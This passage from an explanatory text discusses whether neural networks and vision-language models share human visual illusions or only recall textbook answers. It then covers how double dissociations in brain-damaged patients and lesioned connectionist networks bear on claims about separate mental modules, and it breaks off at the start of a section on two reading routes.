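The networks also differed from people on simpler patterns. In an earlier experiment, people saw slight motion in the same direction for every pair of neighbouring colours in the Rotating Snakes. The original network's predictions roughly matched this, but those of the ten copies did not. For the black and blue pair, three copies predicted significant motion to the right and three to the left. For bars that shaded gradually from one colour to another, the original network predicted motion towards the end that contrasted more with the background, whereas the direction people see depends on brightness.

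One explanation of the human illusion, supported by recordings from macaque monkeys, is that brain cells respond sooner to some parts of the pattern than to others. Kirubeswaran and Storrs also looked inside the original network and found no such simple delays.

If learning to predict video were enough to cause the illusion, all ten copies should have shown it. People differ in how strongly they experience such illusions, but they do not divide as these networks did. The original result therefore depended a good deal on chance in one training run. This is strong evidence against PredNet as a model of the human illusion, but weaker evidence against predictive coding in the brain, which could take a different form.

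### Seeing an illusion or remembering it

*Vision-language models*, which take in images and text and produce text, raise a different problem because their training data contain the famous illusions along with explanations of them. A model's answer that two lines are equal might come from comparing them, or from recognising the Müller-Lyer figure and reproducing the textbook answer.

In 2024 the psychologist Tomer Ullman tried to expose this with what he called "illusion-illusions", pictures that resemble a famous illusion but contain no trick. For example, one disc in an apparent Ebbinghaus figure might really be larger than the other. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested the idea more systematically, with 52 human participants for comparison. They asked separately how each picture looked and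 what was really there. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for the most common human answers.

Shinozaki and colleagues then showed GPT-4o fake versions of the illusions it had got right. In the fakes, the difference was real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14% of them, and Claude 3.5 did so for none. The most common human answers were always correct. In most cases the models correctly described how the fake looked but were wrong about what was there. They therefore most likely got the genuine illusions right by recalling the textbook answer.

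Sun, Li and colleagues extended this approach to 27 illusions and 15 models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026). They changed classic figures so that the usual answer became wrong, for instance by making equal discs unequal. They made the same changes to versions without the misleading surroundings, because a model may fail simply by missing a small difference. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether the targets were the same and whether they were different, and counted a model as correct only if it got both right.

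| Model | Classic illusion | Changed illusion | Plain original | Plain changed | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

The last column divides the drop in accuracy on the illusions by the drop on the plain pictures. GPT-5 lost 87 percentage points on the illusions and 44 on the plain pictures, so about half of its failure can't be due to difficulty seeing the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute that half to memory. The small Qwen model has the lowest ratio in the table but did worst on the changed plain pictures, so a low ratio is not necessarily a good sign.

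Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for the changed figures and fell by 84 points for the classic ones, where the targets really were equal. Sun and colleagues take the rise as evidence that GPT-5 could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But the fall makes it a serious possibility that GPT-5 merely switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different", which would produce much the same pattern.

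Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked newer models about appearance and reality separately. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions in three versions: the normal illusion, a reversed one, and a control without the misleading parts. For many of the illusions, reversal should make the opposite line or disc look larger. He asked each question in eight versions, ranging from one with a false hint to one that stated the correct answer. The November study collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with and without time to reason before replying.

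When Watanabe asked what was physically true, Haiku without reasoning gave the illusory answer in 13% of cases, and the others gave it in 3% or fewer. When he asked how the picture looked, the models gave illusory answers again, and they continued to do so after he had stated the truth. At that point, Sonnet with reasoning still chose the illusory side in 85% of the cases where it named one side as larger or lighter. A fixed preference for "top" or "left" would have produced 50%, because the reversed pictures moved the illusion to the other side. By Watanabe's measures, the content of the picture influenced this model's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions.

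For five illusions, however, at least one of the models gave the illusory answer just as readily when the cause of the illusion was missing. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest an undrawn triangle. Both models usually reported a triangle even after Watanabe had turned the notches outwards, which should have removed it. They seem to have answered from the general look of the figure. For the Rotating Snakes, both models described a motionless control as turning. Sonnet with reasoning nearly always named the direction that people would see in the real illusion, while Haiku named the same direction whichever way the pattern ran.

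Watanabe tested no people, so some mismatches may be due to his drawings. For example, Sonnet showed no consistent bias toward either bar in the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. But Shinozaki and colleagues discarded their own Ponzo picture because only 29% of participants saw the illusion.

The January and November results conflict less than they first appear to. Watanabe's models were good at detecting real differences of 10%, but he tested this only in pictures without the misleading parts. GPT-5 failed mainly when a real difference occurred inside a familiar illusion. Watanabe did not test that combination, so his results don't show whether the newer models would pass Ullman's test.

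The reversed pictures rule out a model that has stored only one answer for each famous figure. They do not rule out a model that detects which disc has small circles around it and applies a rule, learned from text, that such a disc looks larger. Watanabe accepts that his models may have learned how people describe these figures. The models kept reporting the illusion after he told them the truth, but they could have learned this from text too, since textbooks say that the illusion persists.

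### When does a shared error show a shared mechanism?

Before treating a model's human-like errors as evidence about perception, researchers need to rule out copying. A vision-language model can learn these errors from human descriptions, just as a student can learn which line is supposed to look longer without looking at it. MotionNet had no access to descriptions, so its errors with faint patterns are more informative.

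Two different mechanisms can make the same error because they have adapted to the same surroundings, even if neither copies the other. The neural network MotionNet has no eye movements or feedback between its layers, and differs from the brain in many other ways. Rideaux and Welchman argue that it resembles human vision because both are adapted to the structure of natural images. If so, the shared error helps explain why human vision has the bias, but is weaker evidence of how the brain produces it.

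The case for a shared mechanism is stronger when a network is fooled by the same versions of a figure as people are, and to a similar degree. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend a similar standard for object recognition, where researchers can check whether people and networks fail on the same images. Two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time may have little in common if they are wrong about different images. The agreement should also hold after the network is retrained, which PredNet's did not.

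Even if a model's errors closely match people's, the match may not show which mechanism people use. The models of Weiss and colleagues and of Rideaux and Welchman both estimate that faint patterns move slowly, and both misjudge the direction of a thin, faint rhombus. But Weiss and colleagues' model multiplies a measurement by a prior, while Rideaux and Welchman's model, MotionNet, adds a fixed amount to each unit's activity, which matters more when a faint image produces a weak signal. Experiments with faint patterns could not decide between the models if both predicted the same errors. Rideaux and Welchman had to make speed uncertain without making the pattern faint, because only then did the two mechanisms predict different errors.

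## What does a double dissociation show?

The best-known double dissociation in memory research comes from two men, HM and KF. To treat HM's epilepsy, surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new events. His *digit span*, the longest string of digits he could repeat, was still a normal six. KF had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident at seventeen. Eleven years later he could repeat two digits at best, but he remembered day-to-day events well.

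The leading theory in the 1960s was that information enters long-term memory only through a short-term store. This theory could easily explain HM's case, since the surgeons could have removed something else that long-term memory needs. But if the theory was right, damage to the short-term store should also harm long-term memory. Tim Shallice later recalled, in a passage that Davies quotes, that when Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to him, he told her the case was "theoretically impossible".

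Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, first looked for a simpler cause of KF's poor repetition. To check whether he was mishearing the digits, they read him lists of digits or letters and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He caught 39 out of 40. In longer lists of words he caught 28 of the 30 countries, colours and animals, so he could understand words at the same speed at which he failed to repeat them. Speaking was not the problem either, because he did no better when he pointed to the digits on a card. He did better with printed digits, repeating 19 of 20 pairs correctly compared with 12 of 20 spoken pairs.

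KF's learning was normal. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven attempts, while healthy people needed nine on average. Two months later he could still recall seven of the words. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.7 for people in their twenties.

KF's results contradict the theory that long-term memory depends on the store that limits digit span. On their own, though, they are compatible with a single memory system in which repeating digits is harder than learning words. HM's results rule this out, because he found repeating digits much easier than learning words.

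Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the research on KF the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that the short-term store is a general workspace for thinking, because a person with so little workspace should be bad at learning and understanding. A defender of the older theory could reply that KF could still hold one item, and that words might pass into long-term memory one at a time. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar patient, JB, who had an average digit span of 3.4 and normal long-term memory for words. Her test results stayed the same for decades after a brain operation.

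### Difficulty and location

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. He wanted to know whether the temporal lobes have a special role in telling things apart by sight. Damage there impairs this ability and can spare the ability to tell things apart by touch, but this could also happen if the temporal lobes served both abilities and vision were more vulnerable to damage. Karl Lashley had found a similar difference in vulnerability in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere in it, seriously disturbed their memory of a complex maze, while their memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%.

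Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with impaired touch and normal vision, to show that touch is not simply harder to damage than vision. He also required this patient's damage to be in a different place, because he wanted to know where in the brain each ability is located, and two patients with damage in the same place could not show this.

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the mind more than the brain, dropped the condition about location. HM and KF meet it anyway, because KF's damage was in the left parietal region, behind and above HM's. Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but by 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that even a double dissociation does not make the conclusion logically certain.

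### How one system can imitate two

In 1988 Shallice showed that opposite patterns in two patients can still come from one damaged system. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same system. Performance on task I holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. Patient A has mild damage and patient B has severe damage:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
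| Patient A | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 10 | 20 |
| Patient C | 60 | 90 |

A and B differ only in how much damage they have, and B is worse than A at both tasks. Their results still look like a double dissociation, because A does better at task I than at task II and B does the reverse. Shallice called this kind of dissociation a *resource artefact*. The "resource" is whatever the system has less of after damage, such as working connections.

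This explanation fails for patient C. C's system would need more damage than A's to explain why C is worse at task I, but less damage to explain why C is better at task II. Shallice's test therefore compares the two patients with each other on each task. If each patient does better than the other on one task, the results form a *crossover*, which differing amounts of damage to one shared system cannot produce.

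This argument assumes that the system has only one resource, that losing more of it never improves performance, and that the patients were alike before their injuries. If C had always been unusually good at task II, the crossover might have little to do with brain damage.

### What a crossover leaves open

A crossover requires only some difference in what two tasks depend on, so it doesn't show that they depend on entirely separate systems. HM and KF, for example, must have used some of the same components to repeat digits and to learn a spoken list, because both tasks require a person to hear words and say them.

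The tasks may even depend on exactly the same modules. The philosopher Clark Glymour imagined a system that names rectangles and ovals, and needs both of its modules to name either shape. Ovals are harder for the first module to process, and rectangles are harder for the second. Slight damage to the first module leaves a patient able to name rectangles but not ovals, and slight damage to the second does the reverse. A researcher who saw both patterns would be right to infer that there are two modules, but wrong to infer that one is for rectangles and the other for ovals.

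Shallice also gave an example of a double dissociation without separate modules. One patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another patient has the opposite problem. The cells that respond to different places form a continuous map, with no separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees, and the location of each patient's blind spot depends on where on the map the damage falls. Psychologists have since produced double dissociations in connectionist networks that have no separate modules for the two tasks.

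John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988. They worried that performance on one task might improve as the shared process weakens, perhaps because the process interferes with that task. Two patients could then show a crossover even if both tasks depended on a single process. Dunn and Kirsner therefore looked for a *reversed association*, in which the scores on two tasks rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The three patients in the table meet this standard, because A is better than B at both tasks, but A and C are each better at one. If a single process always helped or always hindered each task, the scores would either always rise together or always move in opposite directions.

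Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accept that a reversed association rules out a single process but show that, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim, the two processes need not vary independently. In their counterexample, the second process weakens as the first gets stronger. If p is the strength of the first process, performance on task I is p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on task II depends only on p and rises with it, both scores rise at first, and then one falls while the other keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though the strength of one process can be worked out from the strength of the other.

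### Statistics for a single patient

Test scores depend partly on luck. If the normal range on a test starts at 60, a patient who scores 59 counts as impaired and one who scores 61 does not, although their scores might be reversed the next day. The psychologist John Crawford and his colleagues therefore proposed that a patient's scores on two tasks should count as a dissociation only if they fall on either side of the cut-off and the gap between them is unusually large compared with the gaps healthy people show.

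Crawford also developed tests for comparing one patient with a small group of healthy people, known as controls. An ordinary calculation treats the average and spread of the control group as if they were exactly right for the whole population, which makes patients look more abnormal than they are. Crawford's test allows for the error in a small group of n people:

t = (patient's score − control average) ÷ (control standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n))

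The standard deviation measures how widely the controls' scores vary. The further t is from zero, the less likely a healthy person is to get the patient's score.

*A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a current dispute over whether a separate verbal short-term store exists. The main alternative is that people remember a list by keeping their long-term knowledge of the words active, so damage to that knowledge should make it harder to repeat lists. Bormann and colleagues compared nine patients who had a problem like KF's with HS, a physician who had trouble recognising, understanding and producing words after a brain haemorrhage.

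HS named 10 of 20 pictures and repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits. One of the nine, KK, named 19 pictures but repeated only 18 lists. Twenty controls repeated an average of 55 lists, with a standard deviation of 4.4, which gives HS a t of −3.5, so HS was impaired on both tasks. But Shallice's test compares the patients with each other, and their scores cross over. To compare two patients, the method divides the difference between them by the control standard deviation times √2. For the digit lists this gives (39 − 18) ÷ (4.4 × √2), or 3.4, which is too large to attribute to chance. KK was 79, and age may explain part of the difference, since a few controls in their seventies averaged only 42 lists. But RJM, who was 56, repeated 23 lists and also did significantly worse than HS.

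Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer (2026) replied in *No evidence yet for functional independence of verbal short-term memory* that damage to language should affect list repetition only if it affects the processes that repetition uses. HS had repeated all 40 single words correctly. They also pointed to a model of a single language system in which activation fades too quickly after damage. Fading that is slightly too fast mainly impairs list repetition, while much faster fading impairs single words as well.

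This second argument appeals to a resource artefact. Bormann (2026) replied in *Both dissociations need to be considered* that it explains only half of the evidence. Nobody has shown that the model can produce a patient like HS. Faster fading also causes naming errors in the model, whereas seven of the nine patients with poor short-term memory named pictures normally, and the other two named 18, just below the normal range of 19 to 20.

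The crossover is good evidence that naming pictures and repeating digits do not depend on a single resource. It is weaker evidence for a store outside the language system, because HS could still repeat words and may have used the same intact knowledge of their sounds to repeat lists. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, suspects that the disagreement between the two sides is partly about labels, since repeating a list is both a memory task and a language task. He suggests damaging computer models of the rival theories to see which can reproduce all ten patients' performance.

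### Which architectures can patients reveal?

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asked whether any method could identify the architecture of the mind from a full record of what patients can and cannot do. He thought researchers who argued about the value of double dissociations should have been asking this instead. He started with the field's usual assumptions, that people share one architecture and that damage only removes parts. He added the generous assumptions that a skill is either intact or lost, that it is lost if any part of its pathway is missing, and that every possible combination of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

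One of his abstract examples is easier to follow when applied to words. Suppose that people can hear or read a word and respond by saying or writing it. This gives four skills: repeating, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. If all four pass through one central module, then a patient who can still repeat and copy must have that module, both inputs and both outputs intact, and so must have all four skills. A patient who had lost only the ability to read aloud would refute this design, and might lead researchers to propose a separate pathway for reading aloud.

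In cases like this, researchers can succeed by choosing the design that allows the fewest patterns of loss and replacing it whenever a patient contradicts it. Eventually they will reach the right design and keep it, although they can never be sure that no future patient will contradict it. Some details will remain hidden, such as whether a component is really two modules in a row. Glymour concluded that no type of evidence is special, and that what matters is which patterns of intact and lost skills occur, whether or not they form double dissociations.

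He then added Shallice's assumption that a partly damaged module fails first at whatever demands most of it. If reading aloud demands the most of the central module, slight damage can remove reading aloud and leave the other three skills intact. The patient who refuted the design is now compatible with it. Glymour concluded that identifying modules from patterns of loss is "hopeless" unless researchers know how much each skill demands of each module. He wanted researchers to put much more effort into measuring these demands, and did not think the whole field was hopeless.

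This is a serious difficulty, because a task that healthy people find easy might still be demanding for one particular module. But Glymour considered only which skills patients keep and lose, and researchers often know more. For example, a record that GR failed to read "guilty" would omit the informative fact that he said "hangman" instead.

Davies replied that Glymour was asking for too much, because an inference to the best explanation needs only evidence that makes one theory more probable relative to another. To illustrate, he imagined a brain with only two locations. On one theory, a single system spread over the whole brain performs two tasks. Davies supposed that the chance of two patients showing a double dissociation would then be 0.001.

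The other theory is that each task has its own system. Davies gave equal odds to two versions of this theory. If both systems are spread over the whole brain, the chance of a double dissociation is still 0.001. If each system has its own location, the chance is 0.1 when the patients have damage in different places and zero when they have damage in the same place. If these two patterns of damage are equally likely, the overall chance for separate systems is 0.0255. A double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as probable if the systems are separate.

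Even after the double dissociation, a single system might still be more probable than separate ones. If other evidence had made a single system 100 times as probable beforehand, it would still be about four times as probable afterward.

If brain scans show that the two patients have damage in different places, the case is stronger, and the figure rises from 25.5 to 50.5. Teuber's condition about location can therefore help even researchers who care only about the mind, provided each system is in the same place in both patients.

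Davies made up these probabilities for the example. The result depends heavily on how often damage to a single system produces a double dissociation by chance. Researchers can estimate that rate by damaging a connectionist network thousands of times and counting the double dissociations.

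## Can a network without separate modules produce a double dissociation?

Patients with deep dyslexia, GR's disorder, usually read concrete words much better than abstract ones. PW, for example, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In 1981 Elizabeth Warrington described a man, CAV, with the opposite problem. He failed to read "milk" and "tree" but read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior", and overall read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so different amounts of damage to a single resource could not explain both. The psychologist David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced both patterns by damaging a network that had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, although the patterns would naturally suggest that the reading system has such components.

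### Two kinds of damage to one network

In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) trained their network to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. The words formed 20 pairs, each with one concrete and one abstract word that differed by a single letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role". Letter units sent activity through ten intermediate units to 98 meaning units, each of which stood for a feature such as "living", "found in woods" or "has duration". The second half of the network, which Plaut and Shallice left undamaged, turned these features into speech sounds.

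The meaning units also exchanged activity with ten *clean-up units*. The *feed-forward* connections, which run from letters to meaning, first produced a rough version of a word's meaning. Activity then passed repeatedly between the meaning units and the clean-up units, and this clean-up loop moved the rough version closer to a meaning that the network had learned. The network used both the feed-forward connections and the clean-up loop for every word.

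Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7. They had an independent reason for this difference, because people find it easier to state facts about a tart than about tact. Features that often occur together can support one another, so the loop helped the concrete words more, and the abstract words depended more on an accurate first estimate.

The undamaged network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed connections at random, making 50 different lesions for each location and amount of damage. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but relatively spared concrete ones. The first guess was now poor for every word, but the loop could still correct it for many of the concrete words.

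Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words had lost the support they relied on, while the first guess was often good enough for an abstract word. Milder damage to the loop produced no clear difference between the two kinds of word. Plaut and Shallice had built in the difference in features, but they had not chosen how it would interact with damage and had not expected the reversal.

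The network also made some of the same errors as patients. After one lesion it read "plan" as "tart", apparently because it confused "plan" with "flan" and then made an error of meaning. Patients with deep dyslexia occasionally do the same, as when one read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". A single lesion to the network could cause both errors of meaning and the difficulty with abstract words, which earlier theories had attributed to separate impairments.

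### Are the two pathways modules?

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes the network as having no separable components. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", which he would rather not use. The clean-up loop seems to be a module in the loose sense usual in cognitive neuropsychology, because it does a different job from the feed-forward connections and Plaut and Shallice damaged it separately.

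But the loop is not a module for concrete words. The network is a working example of Glymour's imaginary system for naming rectangles and ovals, in which both modules serve both tasks. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, standard neuropsychological reasoning would nevertheless lead researchers to infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

The challenge would be stronger if damage to one pathway produced both patterns. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that this sometimes happened in Plaut's simulations, depending on which connections he removed. Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its letter units fed straight into its meaning units, and the meaning units fed back into one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten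 copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at a time.

After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 copies of the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more, so the two sets of connections had come to play different roles, though nobody had designed them to.

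Malharin and colleagues treat the first result as a double dissociation within a single set of connections. However, they counted any network that was further from the right answer on one kind of word than on the other, however small the difference, whereas Crawford's tests would count a patient only if the difference were unusually large. The result therefore shows that random damage can affect either kind of word more than the other, but not that it often produces differences as extreme as those in PW and CAV.

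### What happens as networks get larger

Simulated networks are tiny compared with a brain, and this can make double dissociations too easy to find. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 intermediate units to copy strings of eight binary digits. It had to repeat 224 of the 256 possible strings unchanged. The other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, were exceptions in which it had to reverse the last three digits.

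| Damage | Errors on regular strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0% |
| All connections weakened together | 0% | 96.9% |

Removing different single connections produced a striking double dissociation, though no part of the network processed only regular strings or only exceptions. Weakening all the connections together impaired performance only on the exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater warned that single connections had too much influence in such a small network, and that the results might not carry over to larger ones.

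Bullinaria explains why damage affects small networks differently from large ones. Each output unit adds up contributions from many intermediate units. In a small network, the total may come from large contributions that nearly cancel out, such as +5 and −4. The total is 1, but losing the first contribution changes it to −4 and reverses the answer. In a larger network, each contribution is usually small compared with the total, so losing one has little effect. Bullinaria reports that as he and Chater enlarged their networks, the cases in which damage mainly harmed regular items disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were more vulnerable.

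Regular items are more robust because a training adjustment that improves the network's answer to one regular item also improves its answers to similar ones. By the end of training, the totals for regular items are further from the point at which the answer would change, so it takes more damage to change it. By this reasoning, an ordinary distributed network should produce one half of a double dissociation easily and the other half hardly ever. Bullinaria found that avoiding misleading results could require tens or hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task itself did.

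Bullinaria also found an exception. Frequent practice protects items in much the same way as regularity does, so irregular items can become robust if the network is trained on them often enough. He presented irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones to a network with 100 intermediate units. Light damage then mostly harmed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. He could produce a crossover by choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage, removing either whole units or single connections.

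This required a careful balance, and Bullinaria himself asks whether it is too unnatural to explain real patients. But irregular words do tend to be common in real languages, because speakers often make rare ones regular or stop using them. A patient who has kept irregular verbs but lost regular ones may have kept the verbs they had practised most. To rule this out, researchers need to compare regular and irregular words of similar frequency.

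Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation without removing any part of their network. Each intermediate unit multiplied its total input by a number called the *gain* before turning it into an output. They trained the network with a gain of 1 and then changed the gain for all of these units together. At low gain, the network did better on new items than on exceptions it had learned, while at high gain it did better on the exceptions.

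Low gain makes units respond more gradually, so the network tends to treat similar inputs alike. This helps with new items that follow the usual pattern, but not with exceptions. High gain makes units respond more sharply to small differences, which helps the network separate an exception from its neighbours. Shallice's argument about crossovers does not apply here, because gain is not a resource of which more is always better. The network works best overall at a middle value. The simulation is relevant to patients only if brain damage can shift something like gain both up and down.

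### How often does random damage produce both patterns?

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow measured how often a single network produces a double dissociation by chance. As Davies describes, in 2006 they trained a network to turn English nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses. The verbs included 824 regular verbs, such as "walk", and 122 irregular verbs, such as "go". The network had a single route, so all the words passed through the same connections. It learned more than 98% of each kind of verb.

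Plunkett and Bandelow then made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a different random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest definition, a copy showed a dissociation if it kept at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. By this definition, 126 copies kept their performance on regular verbs but lost at least half of it on irregular verbs, and one copy showed the reverse.

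Two copies picked at random form a double dissociation if one of them belongs to the 126 and the other is the single reverse case. The two can come in either order, so the probability is:

2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

Davies gives the same figure, about 1.3 in a million, which is roughly 750 times lower than the 0.001 he assumed for a single system in his invented example.

Such rare cases do not need a special cause. In 2000, Patrick Juola and Plunkett had argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a single-route network are just the extreme ends of a bell curve. Another of Plunkett and Bandelow's definitions counts a skill as intact if its score is at least two standard deviations above the average for the damaged copies, and as impaired if it is at least two below. If scores on two skills varied independently along bell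 curves, about seven of the 13,720 copies would have the first skill intact and the second impaired by chance, and about seven would show the reverse.

Even if a one-route network rarely produces a double dissociation, observing one favours two routes only if a two-route network would produce it more often. Davies suggests training one route only on regular verbs and another only on irregular verbs, then damaging the whole network in the same random way as the one-route network. If double dissociations were equally rare in both networks, observing one would favour neither theory.

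Double dissociations could easily be just as rare with two routes, because randomly scattered damage tends to hit both. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that does arithmetic, with 100 units used only for long multiplication, 100 used only for long division and 200 used for both. If ten units are lost at random, the chance that all ten belong to the division module is less than one in a million, so this kind of damage would almost never reveal the modules even though they exist. A stroke damages neighbouring tissue, so it is much more likely to hit one module alone if that module's cells lie close together. A fair comparison between one route and two therefore has to include an assumption about where the damage falls.

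The figure of 1.3 in a million also applies only if researchers pick two patients at random. But they see many patients and write about the unusual ones. Bullinaria notes that the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known, because they place the strongest constraints on theories. This selection greatly increases the chance that a single-route system will eventually produce a published double dissociation.

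Suppose clinicians test 1,000 patients whose damage is like that of Plunkett and Bandelow's copies. They will almost certainly find someone who has lost only irregular verbs. The chance that they will also find at least one patient with the reverse pattern is:

1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 13,720)^1,000 ≈ 0.07

The chance of a double dissociation somewhere in the group is therefore about 7%, more than 50,000 times the chance for a random pair. Finding one would favour two routes over one by a factor of at most 14, even if a two-route system were certain to produce it. With 10,000 patients, the chance under a single route rises to about 52%, and the factor falls below 2. These figures are rough because the rate for the reverse pattern comes from one damaged copy and could easily be several times higher or lower.

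Researchers could learn more by recording how common each pattern is. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a single-route account predicts an imbalance, which was 126 to one in their network, while a modular account allows either pattern to be more common. If unselected patients showed the two patterns about equally often, this would count against their network. A collection of striking cases cannot provide this evidence because nobody knows how many ordinary patients were left out.

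### When the parts are real but the lesions mislead

In the electronic circuit that Chater and Ganis damaged, two gates control whether a new signal gets through, and two others store the latest signal. Repeating and holding a signal each require all four gates, so one might reasonably expect damage to either pair to ruin both tasks. Someone who saw the double dissociation would therefore probably reject this correct description of the circuit.

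The expectation fails because two different faults in the same gate can cause opposite losses. The gate resets the circuit's output from 1 to 0, but only when a control signal sets the circuit to repeat. If the gate is stuck off, the output can never return to 0, so the circuit can still hold a signal but can no longer repeat a stream. If the gate is instead unaffected by the control signal, the circuit repeats normally but loses a stored 1 as soon as a 0 arrives.

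Both faults are equally severe, since each makes the gate give the wrong output for one of the four input combinations. Chater and Ganis argue that neuropsychologists go wrong if they describe damage to a module only by how much of its capacity remains, because the kind of damage also matters. A single logic gate is an extreme case, because its output is always either 0 or 1, but a module in the mind might also fail in more than one way.

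Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried a similar test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, or tiny electronic switches. The simulated chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

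Nearly half of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and nearly half made no difference to any of them. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. If disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results would form a double dissociation, and a careless researcher might conclude that the chip had a part for each game.

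The chip has no parts dedicated to particular games. It went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong appeared, and the games exist only as lists of instructions in memory. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. Losing a transistor stops a game only if that game needs the affected operation at a point where a wrong result is fatal. A different game, or a later stage of the same one, might depend on a different set of transistors.

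One objection is that brains differ greatly from processors, and Jonas and Kording accept that they do. Brain cells are noisy, work in parallel and have far more connections than transistors do. People also lose single brain cells without any noticeable effect, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were indispensable. A stroke is more like losing a whole region of the chip. But Jonas and Kording argue that a good method should have performed better on the processor, because they knew exactly how it worked and could damage it as precisely as they liked.

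A stronger reply is that the games were poor tests. Each game combines thousands of operations, and the experiment recorded only whether the game started. Neuropsychologists try to choose pairs of tasks that differ in as few steps as possible, and they study errors as well as failures. Running short programs on the damaged chip, some that only added numbers and others that only moved them, could probably identify the transistors needed for addition. Wrong sums would provide further clues, as "hangman" did for GR's reading.

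This reply works only if the researcher already has a good idea of which operations the chip performs. Someone who had never heard of addition would have no reason to write a program to test it. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they choose tasks for patients. They ask people to read invented words, for example, because they suspect that readers have a way of turning letters into sounds without recognising the word.

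## Do two reading disorders show that there are two routes from print to speech?

A woman known as JD was 59 when psychologists first tested her reading. By her fifth test, she read 98% of a list of invented words correctly but only 50% of uncommon words with irregular spellings. Healthy people of a similar age read 98% of the same irregular words correctly. Most of her errors were *regularisations*, in which a reader pronounces an irregular word as its spelling suggests, so that "pint" rhymes with "mint". This disorder is called *surface dyslexia*. Playfoot, Billington and Tree (2018) followed its course in JD and one other patient in *Reading and visual word recognition ability in Semantic Dementia is not predicted by semantic performance*.

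Elaine Funnell described the opposite problem, *phonological dyslexia*, in 1983. Her patient WB read about 85% of real words but none of 20 simple invented ones. People with phonological dyslexia find invented words as hard as people with deep dyslexia do, but they do not make GR's errors of meaning. JD and WB read different lists, but the gaps in their scores are so large that one shared resource could hardly explain both.

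### Two routes in a computer program

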